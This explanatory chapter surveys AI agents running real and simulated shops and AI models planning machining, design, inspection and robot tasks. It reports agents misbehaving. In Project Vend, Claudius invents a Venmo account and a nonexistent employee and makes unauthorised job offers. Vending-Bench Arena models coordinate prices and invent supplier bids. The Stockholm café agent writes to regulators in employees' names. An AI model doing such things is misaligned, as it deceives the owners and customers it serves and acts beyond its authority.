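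## Running a shop

A shopkeeper often learns whether a price or an order was sensible only from the money left at the end of the month, whereas a programmer can test code before customers use it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, have let models run shops since 2025. They began with a fridge in an office, and in 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique and a café.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

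Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as its wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

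Claudius's instructions were to make a profit from popular products, and they warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published version has a placeholder where the starting balance should be. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money through decisions like these:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
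- Tungsten cubes became an office craze, and Claudius quoted prices for them without any research. It sold cubes for less than it had paid, which led to the steepest fall in the shop's value.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
- Customers talked it into many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

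Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team had said it was all an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

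### The staff discount in numbers

Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them pointed out that 99% of the shop's customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Let p be the list price of an item, c its cost, d the discount and s the share of sales that get the discount. The average profit per item is

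p(1 − sd) − c.

Anthropic doesn't give the cost of each snack, so suppose one costs $2 and sells for $3, for a profit of $1 without a discount. If the 25% discount applies to 5% of sales, the average profit per snack is about 96 cents (3 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.25) − 2), and a few extra customers would make up the difference. If it applies to 99% of sales, the average profit falls to about 26 cents (3 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.25) − 2). The shop would then have to sell nearly four times as many snacks to earn the same amount, which is a lot to expect from one office.

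Claudius knew the size of the discount, and the employee had told it roughly what share of its customers were employees. But it failed to consider that a discount for nearly every customer amounts to a lower price. It could have kept the discount and raised the list price to $4, so that employees still paid $3.

### Better tools and a second agent

Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase, *Project Vend*, describes a more successful shop. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. A person still had to approve its purchases.

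Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting targets and ruling on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London.

Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs it only part. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Cash was also unreliable with figures. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000,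 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

In one of the simplest and most useful changes, Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and prompts during the phase, and Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts.

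Claudius remained easy to manipulate. After someone reported thefts from the fridge, it offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

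An engineer also asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know that law, but they would probably ask why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions. If the price had risen to $1, the shop would have owed $140 (400 × $0.35), and the proposed terms paid it nothing for taking that risk.

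Wall Street Journal reporters did more damage when Anthropic let them test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. One reporter gave it forged board documents that suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. An agent that accepts such documents without checking them can't protect a shop's money, even if it prices snacks well for honest customers.

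### Vending-Bench and how long runs fail

Andon Labs tested models on a simulated vending machine before it put one in charge of a real fridge. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the test, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and tells a second agent to fill the machine. The simulated customers buy less when prices are too high, and demand also varies with the day of the week, the season and the weather.

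A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score is its net worth, which is the sum of its cash, any money still in the machine, and unsold stock valued at what it cost. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no experience of the task did it once, over five hours.

| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Worst run |
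|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with its starting money minus 12 daily fees. Only three of its five runs increased its net worth. In the best run, it tracked sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, but it also kept ordering products it already had in storage. The score counted unsold stock at full cost, which hid part of this mistake. Someone with a single shop would get only one of these runs, so the spread matters as much as the average.

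Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It then tried to fill the machine and failed. Waiting for the delivery email or checking again later would have solved the problem, but the models rarely did either.

As in most of the database deletions, the agents running the business acted on false beliefs that a quick check would have corrected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and, when the $2 fee continued, reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave it one second to pay $30,926.50, although the goods had arrived. Haiku had looked for them only once, before the delivery. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still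 had about half its starting money. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after hundreds of messages, when the model noticed the date on a delivery email.

Memory limits do not explain this well. Each agent could see only the most recent part of its history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after that memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory. All the agents could keep notes, but Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them.

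### Vending-Bench 2 and the latest scores

These models are now old, and the test has changed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, in which every run covers a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, so an agent can no longer raise it by accumulating unsold stock. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, although nobody appears to have tested this with a person. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete, each with its own vending machine.

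In the latest results, from a competitive run reported on 3 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, a record according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is about 18% of the $63,000 estimate, but the estimate is for a machine without these competitors, so the two are only roughly comparable.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic adds that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers. The benchmark's instructions tell a model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so the models didn't simply misunderstand the task. But a real owner who asks for profit doesn't usually want price-fixing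 or fraud, and a manager with good judgement would know that without being told.

Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (28 May 2026) reported that the model scored worse than its predecessors but behaved better, with less price-fixing. A lower balance can therefore come from better judgement about what is acceptable. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending test, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in a talk on AI Engineer's site (2026) that runs with Opus 4.6 had shifted the company's attention from how much agents earned to how they earned it.

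### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times. Luna found contractors to prepare the shop and hired two people to work in it.

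An employee said Luna kept ordering candles in every size and scent. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. The products have no price labels, so customers have to pick up a phone and ask Luna for the price. Luna charges $28 for a printed mug and $10 for a bar of soap.

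Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes dozens of daily decisions on orders, prices and schedules, most of them made without human input. It says that Luna consults "the Board" when a tool is broken or the strategy is unclear. A post written by the model is weak evidence of how often people intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, which gives them some protection.

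In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. Luna's mistake was failing to apply its own rule. Many human managers would also have dismissed this employee, though probably sooner.

Antipov, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the shop lost about $13,000 early on and that Luna calculated the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $247 a day, and two full-time employees working 40 hours a week at $22 an hour cost another $251 a day. Those two costs add up to $498, so the estimate makes sense only if it means earnings after paying for stock. If the shop keeps half of each sale, it would need to sell about $1,000 of goods a day.

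The shop was still losing money in September, although its employees were content, according to t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026). In the same month, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to SFGate's account of a visit when there were no other customers. Not all of the loss is Luna's fault, because Andon Labs chose the lease and says it runs the shop to learn what AI can do. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs.

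### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

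PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* relays an Associated Press report that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and repeatedly got the bread order wrong. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* says Mona wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees.

The "boom" in that title refers to sales, not profit, of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. Some of the money may have gone on equipment that the café needed anyway, so the falling balance alone doesn't show that Mona ran it badly, and the tomatoes are better evidence of that.

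### Poor commercial sense, eagerness to please and missing records

A model running a shop can make a bad decision for at least three reasons. It may lack commercial sense, it may be trying to please a customer because its training rewarded helpfulness, or it may lack a tool or record that a human manager would have. Some of the cases above point fairly clearly to one of these reasons.

| Decision | Likely main cause | Reason |
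|---|---|---|
| Bringing back the staff discount | Eagerness to please | Claudius had already agreed that nearly every customer got it |
| Selling cubes below cost | Missing record and no research | The first inventory system didn't always display what an item had cost |
| Ignoring $100 for Irn-Bru | Poor commercial sense | Accepting would have pleased the customer too |
| Buying canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Poor commercial sense | Mona was solving a stock problem, not giving in to a customer |
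| Not applying the lateness policy | Missing record | Luna had forgotten the policy |

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training it to be helpful, which made it act like a friend trying to be nice. This explanation fits the discounts, the refunds and the success of the Journal's reporters. It can't explain the orders that no customer had asked for, or Vending-Bench, where most runs failed over problems with deliveries. Eagerness to please also seems to depend on the situation, since Opus 5 showed little of it when competing for the highest balance.

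The improvements in phase two suggest that Claudius did badly in phase one partly because it lacked tools and records. Once it could see its costs and had to research its prices, it usually stopped selling at a loss, though the newer models probably helped too. But it already had web search in phase one and didn't use it before pricing the cubes. A model that sets sensible prices only when a procedure forces it to check has the necessary skill but doesn't judge well when to use it. Such procedures are still useful to an owner, because imposing a checklist is easier than retraining a model.

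### From the simulation to a real shop

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of one model running both a simulated and a real shop with the same tools and instructions. The closest cases give little reason to expect good scores in simulation to carry over to real shops. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human's result on average in the simulation, but its successor, Sonnet 3.7, lost money running the real office fridge. Sonnet 3.5 also worked out that the simulated shop was busier at weekends, whereas Luna, which ran a real shop using the much newer Sonnet 4.6, at first scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush.

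Running a real shop also involves problems that the original simulation left out. Simulated customers respond to prices but don't argue for a discount or forge board minutes, and the agent that fills the machine is never late. Vending-Bench 2 is closer to what Claudius faced because it adds refund demands and dishonest suppliers, but it still has no employees to manage or premises to rent. Anthropic's fridge, the real business most like the simulation, also improved the most.

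## Planning and doing physical work

In the shops and the café, people carry the boxes and make the coffee, while a model decides what to buy and what to charge. In other tests, models plan physical work, such as making a metal part, or direct a robot. The plan has to allow for the shape, stiffness and position of real objects, and the person who requests it rarely mentions all of these.

### A simple brass part

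Karvonen is an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), he described a task he had been giving leading models since GPT-4 came out. He shows the model a small brass part and asks for a detailed plan for making it on a lathe and a milling machine. A lathe spins the metal against a cutting tool to make round shapes. A milling machine holds the metal still and moves a spinning cutter over it to make flat faces and holes.

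The part is a round bar 3/16 of an inch (4.8 mm) thick and about two inches long. It has delicate screw threads, two flat faces on opposite sides near one end with threaded holes, and another hole that runs across the bar near the other end. Karvonen thinks most machinists in a small workshop would find it routine. His corrections to the models' plans suggest roughly these steps:

1. On the lathe, grip a brass bar much thicker than the part and cut it down to the final diameter in one deep pass.
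2. Use a grooving tool for the square shoulder next to the grip, where an ordinary turning tool can't reach.
3. Cut the part almost free, then break off the last bit by hand so that it doesn't fall and damage its threads.
4. On the mill, hold the part by one end, cut the two flats and make the threaded holes.
5. Grip the part somewhere else, so that the clamp no longer covers the place for the last hole. Start that hole with a small spot drill, which keeps the main drill from wandering off centre, and then drill it.

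The models made two kinds of mistake. Most misread the part's shape. Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro never produced a reasonable description of it. They missed the flats and holes, or described nonexistent holes running along the part's length. Many of these models match some human experts on MMMU, a widely used test of questions about images, so a high score there doesn't mean a model can read the shape of a simple part.

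Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. On about one attempt in four it identified most of the main features without inventing others, though it always missed the rounded corners of the flats, which a machinist needs in order to choose a cutter. This made the second kind of mistake, in physical reasoning, easier to recognise, because a bad plan could no longer be put down to a misread part. Gemini's plans included these errors:

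- It clamped one end in a collet block, a holder for round bars, and machined the other end. It then rotated the block to drill the last hole, but that hole belongs in the end that the block is still covering.
- It cut the square shoulder right beside the grip with a tool that can't get into the corner.
- It chose a spot drill so wide that it would probably hit the neighbouring shoulder before its tip reached the right place.
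- It measured the second stage of the work from the rough end of the bar instead of a finished surface, which would put the later features in the wrong place.

The blocked hole resembles the car wash question because the drill has to reach the metal, just as the car has to be at the car wash. Anyone who pictured the clamp would notice that it blocks the hole.

This evidence covers only one part, and the person who set the task judged the results without a mark scheme or a count of failures. It shows what kinds of mistakes models made in 2025 better than how often they made them.

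### How a textbook plan ruins the part

Gemini's most instructive mistake was about stiffness. Unless Karvonen asked, it didn't mention the risk that the brass part would bend away from the cutting tool or vibrate against it (called chatter). Machinists have a rule of thumb that a part needs special attention if its length is more than three times its diameter, and the brass part's ratio is more than ten.

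The size of the problem follows from a standard engineering formula. A bar held at one end bends at its free end by

δ = FL³/(3EI),

where F is the sideways force, L is the free length and E is the stiffness of the material. I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and for a round bar of diameter d it equals πd⁴/64. Because the length is cubed, doubling it makes the bar bend 2³ = 8 times as far.

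Suppose the tool pushes sideways with a force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water. Brass has a stiffness of about 100,000 newtons per square millimetre, and a bar 4.76 mm thick has an I of about 25.3 mm⁴. With 50 mm of the bar sticking out of the grip, the free end bends by

20 × 50³ / (3 × 100,000 × 25.3) ≈ 0.33 mm.

The tool then leaves an extra 0.33 mm on the radius, so the finished end is about 0.66 mm too thick, or 14% of its diameter. The bar hardly bends close to the grip, so the diameter there is nearly right and the part comes out tapered.

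| Bar | Free length | Sideways force | Bend at the free end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin (4.8 mm) | 25 mm | 20 N | 0.04 mm |
| Thin (4.8 mm) | 50 mm | 20 N | 0.33 mm |
| Thick (19 mm) | 50 mm | 20 N | 0.001 mm |
| Thick (19 mm) | 50 mm | 400 N | 0.03 mm |

Karvonen's method starts with a bar 3/4 of an inch thick, four times the final diameter, which makes it 4⁴ = 256 times as stiff as the finished part. The tool works from the free end towards the grip and cuts to the final diameter in one pass, so there is always thick metal between the tool and the grip. Typical advice is to take several light cuts, because a light cut pushes less hard, but by the last cut the bar is almost as thin as the finished part and bends easily even under a small force. A single deep cut needs far more force, but even with 20 times the force, the thick bar bends less than a tenth as far as the thin one.

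When Karvonen did ask about chatter, Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses against the free end of the bar. Karvonen writes that this part leaves little room for the support, and that the pressure can make the soft brass bow. Someone who had never used a lathe might well accept the suggestion, because a tailstock is the usual solution for long parts.

### A later test with engineering drawings

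Andy, a mechanical engineer, later built a more precise version of the task in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 had to turn an engineering drawing into a list of operations in a fixed format. The test used two parts, both made entirely on a lathe. A program marked each plan with 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks, which covered details such as tool choice, the order of operations and where each cut starts and ends.

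The score is the percentage of checks that a plan passes, but a plan with a high score can still ruin the part. If a plan leaves out a support, the part bends and every later measurement is wrong. Andy therefore treats any score below 100% as a failure, except for some plans above about 95% whose only mistakes were harmless, such as choosing a clamp that takes longer to set up.

This standard is demanding. If a model had a 98% chance of passing each of 40 checks, and the checks were independent, it would have about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of passing them all. At 95% per check, that would fall to 13%. In reality, mistakes cluster because one forgotten step can fail several checks, so a model that learned to remember that step could improve suddenly.

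Models sometimes produced a working plan for the simpler of the two parts. None did for the harder one, and many of the answers were impossible to score. The models appeared to get lost in long reasoning, especially Claude Opus 4.6.

The models also got some things right that one might expect them to miss. One of the available bars was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting the part off. Every model rejected that bar every time, although the drawing doesn't indicate that extra length is needed for gripping. The models usually aimed for the middle of the permitted size range, and they removed the tailstock before cutting the part free.

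The models' mistakes mostly came from overlooking what a later step would need. Most models often didn't plan to cut a couple of millimetres past the end of the part, which leaves room to separate it cleanly, though Gemini usually did. Models also left out the tailstock or didn't reset the position display, even though they had used both correctly elsewhere. Asking them to review their own plans didn't raise their scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

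The later task was also easier, so the difference between the two tests may not reflect a year of progress. It supplied a fixed list of tools and bars, which ruled out some impossible ideas, and it involved no milling, the step that produced the blocked hole in the earlier test. The designer of the original brass part has kept trying newer models on it, and reported in 2026 that even Claude Fable 5 showed no improvement. DeepSeek V4-Preview interpreted the shape better than Claude Opus 4.8 did, but proposed standing the part on end to drill the hole that runs across it, which would put the hole down the length of the bar.

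### Designing parts on a computer

Models seem to do better when a program can check their work as they go. In computer-aided design (CAD), the designer describes a part as a 3D model, which software can display or test immediately. *Can frontier LLMs solve CAD tasks?* (KerrickStaley, 2026) tested leading models in February with a simulator that also lets the model ask for pictures of its design. In the discussion that followed, the maintainer of another CAD benchmark was surprised that a pass or fail from the simulator had apparently been enough for the models to build robust designs. In their experience, giving models pictures of their work doesn't help much. If so, models may find it easier to correct a design from a pass or fail result than from pictures.

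By August 2026, one blogger was much more enthusiastic. *Artificial Intelligence doing CAD* (tspi.at, 2026) describes using the strongest hosted models for engineering tasks lasting several hours in FreeCAD, a free design program. It reports that models running on the writer's own computer can't yet do the same. McCarthy and Perrett (2026), writing for the design software company Autodesk, are more cautious. They describe a test built from professional designers' editing requests and find that leading models are improving but are nowhere close to human designers.

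The two accounts may both be right, because the tasks differ. Someone who wants a new bracket can accept any shape that fits, but someone editing a design wants a particular change and nothing else altered. Even a good design may be impossible to make. For example, a program can draw a sharp inside corner that no round cutter could reach.

### Choosing tools from a picture

A model that plans physical work from a picture has to see what is there, then decide what to use. *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. Its benchmark, PhysTool-Bench, has 2,510 pictures of places such as workshops and kitchens. Each picture shows 8.6 tools on average, and the job needs about three of them. (*PhysToolBench* (2025) is a different test.) One job is to prepare a wooden shelf, which takes a handsaw, a plane and a vacuum cleaner, in that order.

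In one task, the model must list every tool in the picture. Its F1 score falls when it misses a tool or names one that isn't there. In the other task, the model gets an instruction and must pick exactly the right tools in a workable order.

| Model | Recognising tools (F1) | Perfect plans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.4% | 5.7% |
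| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 5.6% |

Gemini and GPT-4o recognise tools about equally well, but Gemini produces nearly four times as many perfect plans, so differences in recognition can't explain the gap. The test may favour Gemini, however, because Gemini models chose the sets of tools and checked the answer key.

Longer jobs were much harder. Gemini picked the right first tool 54% to 57% of the time, however many tools the job needed, but the share of its plans that were perfect fell from 34.5% for jobs needing two tools to 0.5% for jobs needing six or more.

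Ma and colleagues conclude that the weaker step is deciding, because models lack a practical sense of what tools are for. Their own breakdown of the errors is less one-sided. They examined 100 of Gemini's failures and sorted the tools it had missed:

| What happened to the missed tool | Share |
|---|---|
| Gemini named it when listing tools but left it out of the plan | 41.3% |
| It was clearly visible, but Gemini never named it | 36.7% |
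| It was partly hidden or too small to recognise | 22% |

The first row covers failures to decide and the other two cover failures to see, which account for 58.7% of the missed tools. The researchers also point out that Grounding DINO, a program that only detects objects, found 70.5% of the tools, 13.4 points more than Gemini. But they gave it the names of the tools to look for, which makes the task easier, and Qwen3-VL-Plus found 65.4% without such a list. Deciding is clearly a weakness, as the comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o also suggests, but better vision would help too.

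The human comparison comes from one member of the research team, who got 38% of 100 tasks exactly right, and 75% on subjects they knew very well. The benchmark therefore tests knowledge of particular trades as much as common sense, and a model that can't set up an unfamiliar workshop is no worse than most people. The marking is also strict, because one unnecessary tool makes a plan wrong. When extra tools were allowed, Gemini's score rose to 32.1% and the human's to 49%.

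An image generator made most of the pictures, but this seems to matter little. Plans were perfect 19.4% of the time on a set of real photographs and 19.9% of the time on generated ones.

### Inspecting manufactured parts

In *FORGE*, Jian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on three inspection jobs from manufacturing: finding a part that doesn't belong in a batch, finding a part that doesn't fit an assembly, and identifying damage on a surface. They also ran simpler tests on five of the models to find the cause of the errors. In one, the model had to match the letters printed on a picture to the positions of the parts. In another, it got a full list of the parts an assembly should contain and had to name the missing one, if any.

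| Model | Matching letters and positions | Naming the missing part | When a flat washer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 90.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.1% | 86.2% | 23.3% |
| Seed 1.6 | 70.6% | 74.9% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 68.3% | 27.2% | 36.7% |

Most of the models could usually find a part and notice that one was missing, but all five had trouble with flat washers, the thin metal rings that go under a screw or nut. They could tell that a washer was missing but not which kind, although the flat and spring washers in the assembly look different. Jian and colleagues conclude that models can locate parts well enough but lack knowledge of manufacturing. In the full tests, models were also worse at spotting a part of the wrong size than a part of the wrong type. One model decided that a nut was too small when a block beside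 it was actually too large.

That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A model can locate a washer without seeing the details that distinguish it from another washer, so good scores on locating parts don't rule out poor vision. But the models improved on the picture versions of the sorting and assembly tasks when given examples with worked answers, while pictures of correct parts alone sometimes made them worse. This supports the view that they lacked information about what to check.

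Seed 1.6 also made the opposite mistake. When nothing was missing, it answered correctly only 43.3% of the time and otherwise reported that a part was missing when it was there. This is another example of over-application, and in a factory it would mean stopping the line to repair good products.

The models did worst at identifying surface damage. Each had to choose between a crack, a cut, a dent, a deformation and no damage, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 18 models scored between 8.7% and 28.3% without examples, and the best reached 47.1% with worked examples. The weaker step here is probably seeing the damage, because the models got three flat views of the part instead of the 3D scan, and a shallow dent could easily disappear in those views. A commenter on *FORGE* asked how much depth the views lose. The researchers replied that they were testing existing general models,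 which can't read 3D scans directly, and agreed that better handling of 3D data might help most with surface details.

### A robot that passes the butter

In these tests a model describes what someone should do or what it sees. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine tests, has also put models in charge of a robot, in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The small wheeled robot has a tray, a camera and a laser scanner that maps the building. It has no arms, so people load and unload the tray.

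The simple design separates the model's choices from the robot's mechanical abilities. The model gives commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" or "go to this point on the map", and the robot's own software steers around obstacles. Three people also controlled the robot with the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand. The people used the same wheels, camera and map as the models, so these can't explain why the people did so much better.

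Each model tried each of six tasks five times.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
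| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The clearest failures of judgement are in tasks that need little skill at driving the robot. To pass the waiting task, a model only had to pause or say that it would wait. Grok 4 instead announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, presumably with the butter still on the tray. A delivery worker who found an empty desk would ask where the person was, but none of the six models tested noticed that the person they were looking for had left their desk.

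Other scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right package but tried to check it up close, turned the robot too far, got lost and gave up. That counts as a failure, although checking first was sensible. Sharrock and colleagues attribute its 60% on the route-planning task mostly to luck. Models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and after repeated failures the robot sometimes drifted around the corner and got close enough to the kitchen. With five attempts per task, one lucky run changes a score by 20 points. People scored 67% on the waiting task, which suggests that the messaging system was awkward for them as well as for the models.

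Some early incidents combined a bad choice with poor control. Models tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. One model recognised some stairs as a hazard and moved closer to photograph them for a warning, but misjudged the distance and drove the robot over the edge. In another early test, the charging dock broke, which no command could have fixed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first sensibly suggested that a person check it, but after repeated instructions to dock, the model began to write pages of jokes about its existential crisis. The researchers couldn't reproduce this behaviour with newer models.

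Training a model for robotics didn't clearly help. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained to reason about physical spaces, averaged 27%, less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it may be based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the training may still have helped. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Karvonen thinks models are bad at machining mainly because they have little to learn from. Much of what machinists know is tacit. They learn it through practice and rarely write it down, because it is quicker to show an apprentice how to hold a thin bar than to describe every detail. Programmers don't write down all their reasoning either, but their work is itself text and comes with a history of every change, while a finished metal part doesn't show how the machinist clamped it.

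Practice is also harder to arrange. A model can write a program, run the tests and try again within seconds. But a badly machined part may seem fine and then break years later, and a crash can wreck an expensive machine. Karvonen says he caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning, which he considers normal.

This explains some of Gemini's mistakes better than others. Starting with an oversized bar and making one deep cut goes against the usual written advice, so a model trained mostly on text has little reason to suggest it. But the rule about long, thin parts and the bending formula are both ordinary textbook knowledge, and Gemini could discuss tailstocks once someone mentioned chatter, so it had the relevant information but didn't apply it to warn of the risk. Noticing the blocked hole required only keeping track of where the clamp was, which takes no workshop experience.

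Simulation could replace some of the missing experience, depending on what the software includes. Software can already simulate most cutting operations on computer-controlled machines, as Karvonen acknowledges, so a model could practise thousands of times without breaking anything. But a simulator that treated the brass as perfectly rigid would show the blocked hole and not the bending bar. Many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation. Machinists also rely on touch, and a finger can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch that a camera wouldn't show.

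Better vision would help models read a part or spot a dent, but the brass part example gives little support to those who expect it to fix planning as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Preview both saw the part better than their rivals, then proposed operations that couldn't produce it.

Training on specialised examples has worked better so far, at least for inspection. Jian and colleagues trained a small model with 3 billion parameters to find the wrong screw in a batch, then tested it on nuts, which it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy on nuts nearly doubled, roughly matching the 54% scored by a model 78 times larger. Guessing would have scored 25%, but the small model was still far from reliable. Finding the odd nut in a batch is also much simpler than planning how to make a nut.

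Training examples for planning may already exist. Andy suspects that machine shops around the world have old hard drives full of drawings, along with the machine instructions for making each part and the inspectors' measurements of the finished part. A model could learn from these which plans had worked. The files for a part like Karvonen's would show that someone had cut the bar to size in one deep pass, but probably not why or what they had tried first.

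## Why skill and judgement come apart

A model that leaves the car at home and an agent that deletes a live database have both chosen badly, but not necessarily for the same reason. People who study these failures offer five main explanations. Each predicts something different, so evidence can partly distinguish them. More than one can apply to the same failure. For example, a model might not use something it knows because of how developers trained it.

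### Knowledge that goes unused

Perhaps a model has learned that a car wash needs a car but fails to apply this when someone asks whether to walk there. If so, it should answer correctly when asked about the fact directly, and rewording the question about walking without adding information should change its choice.

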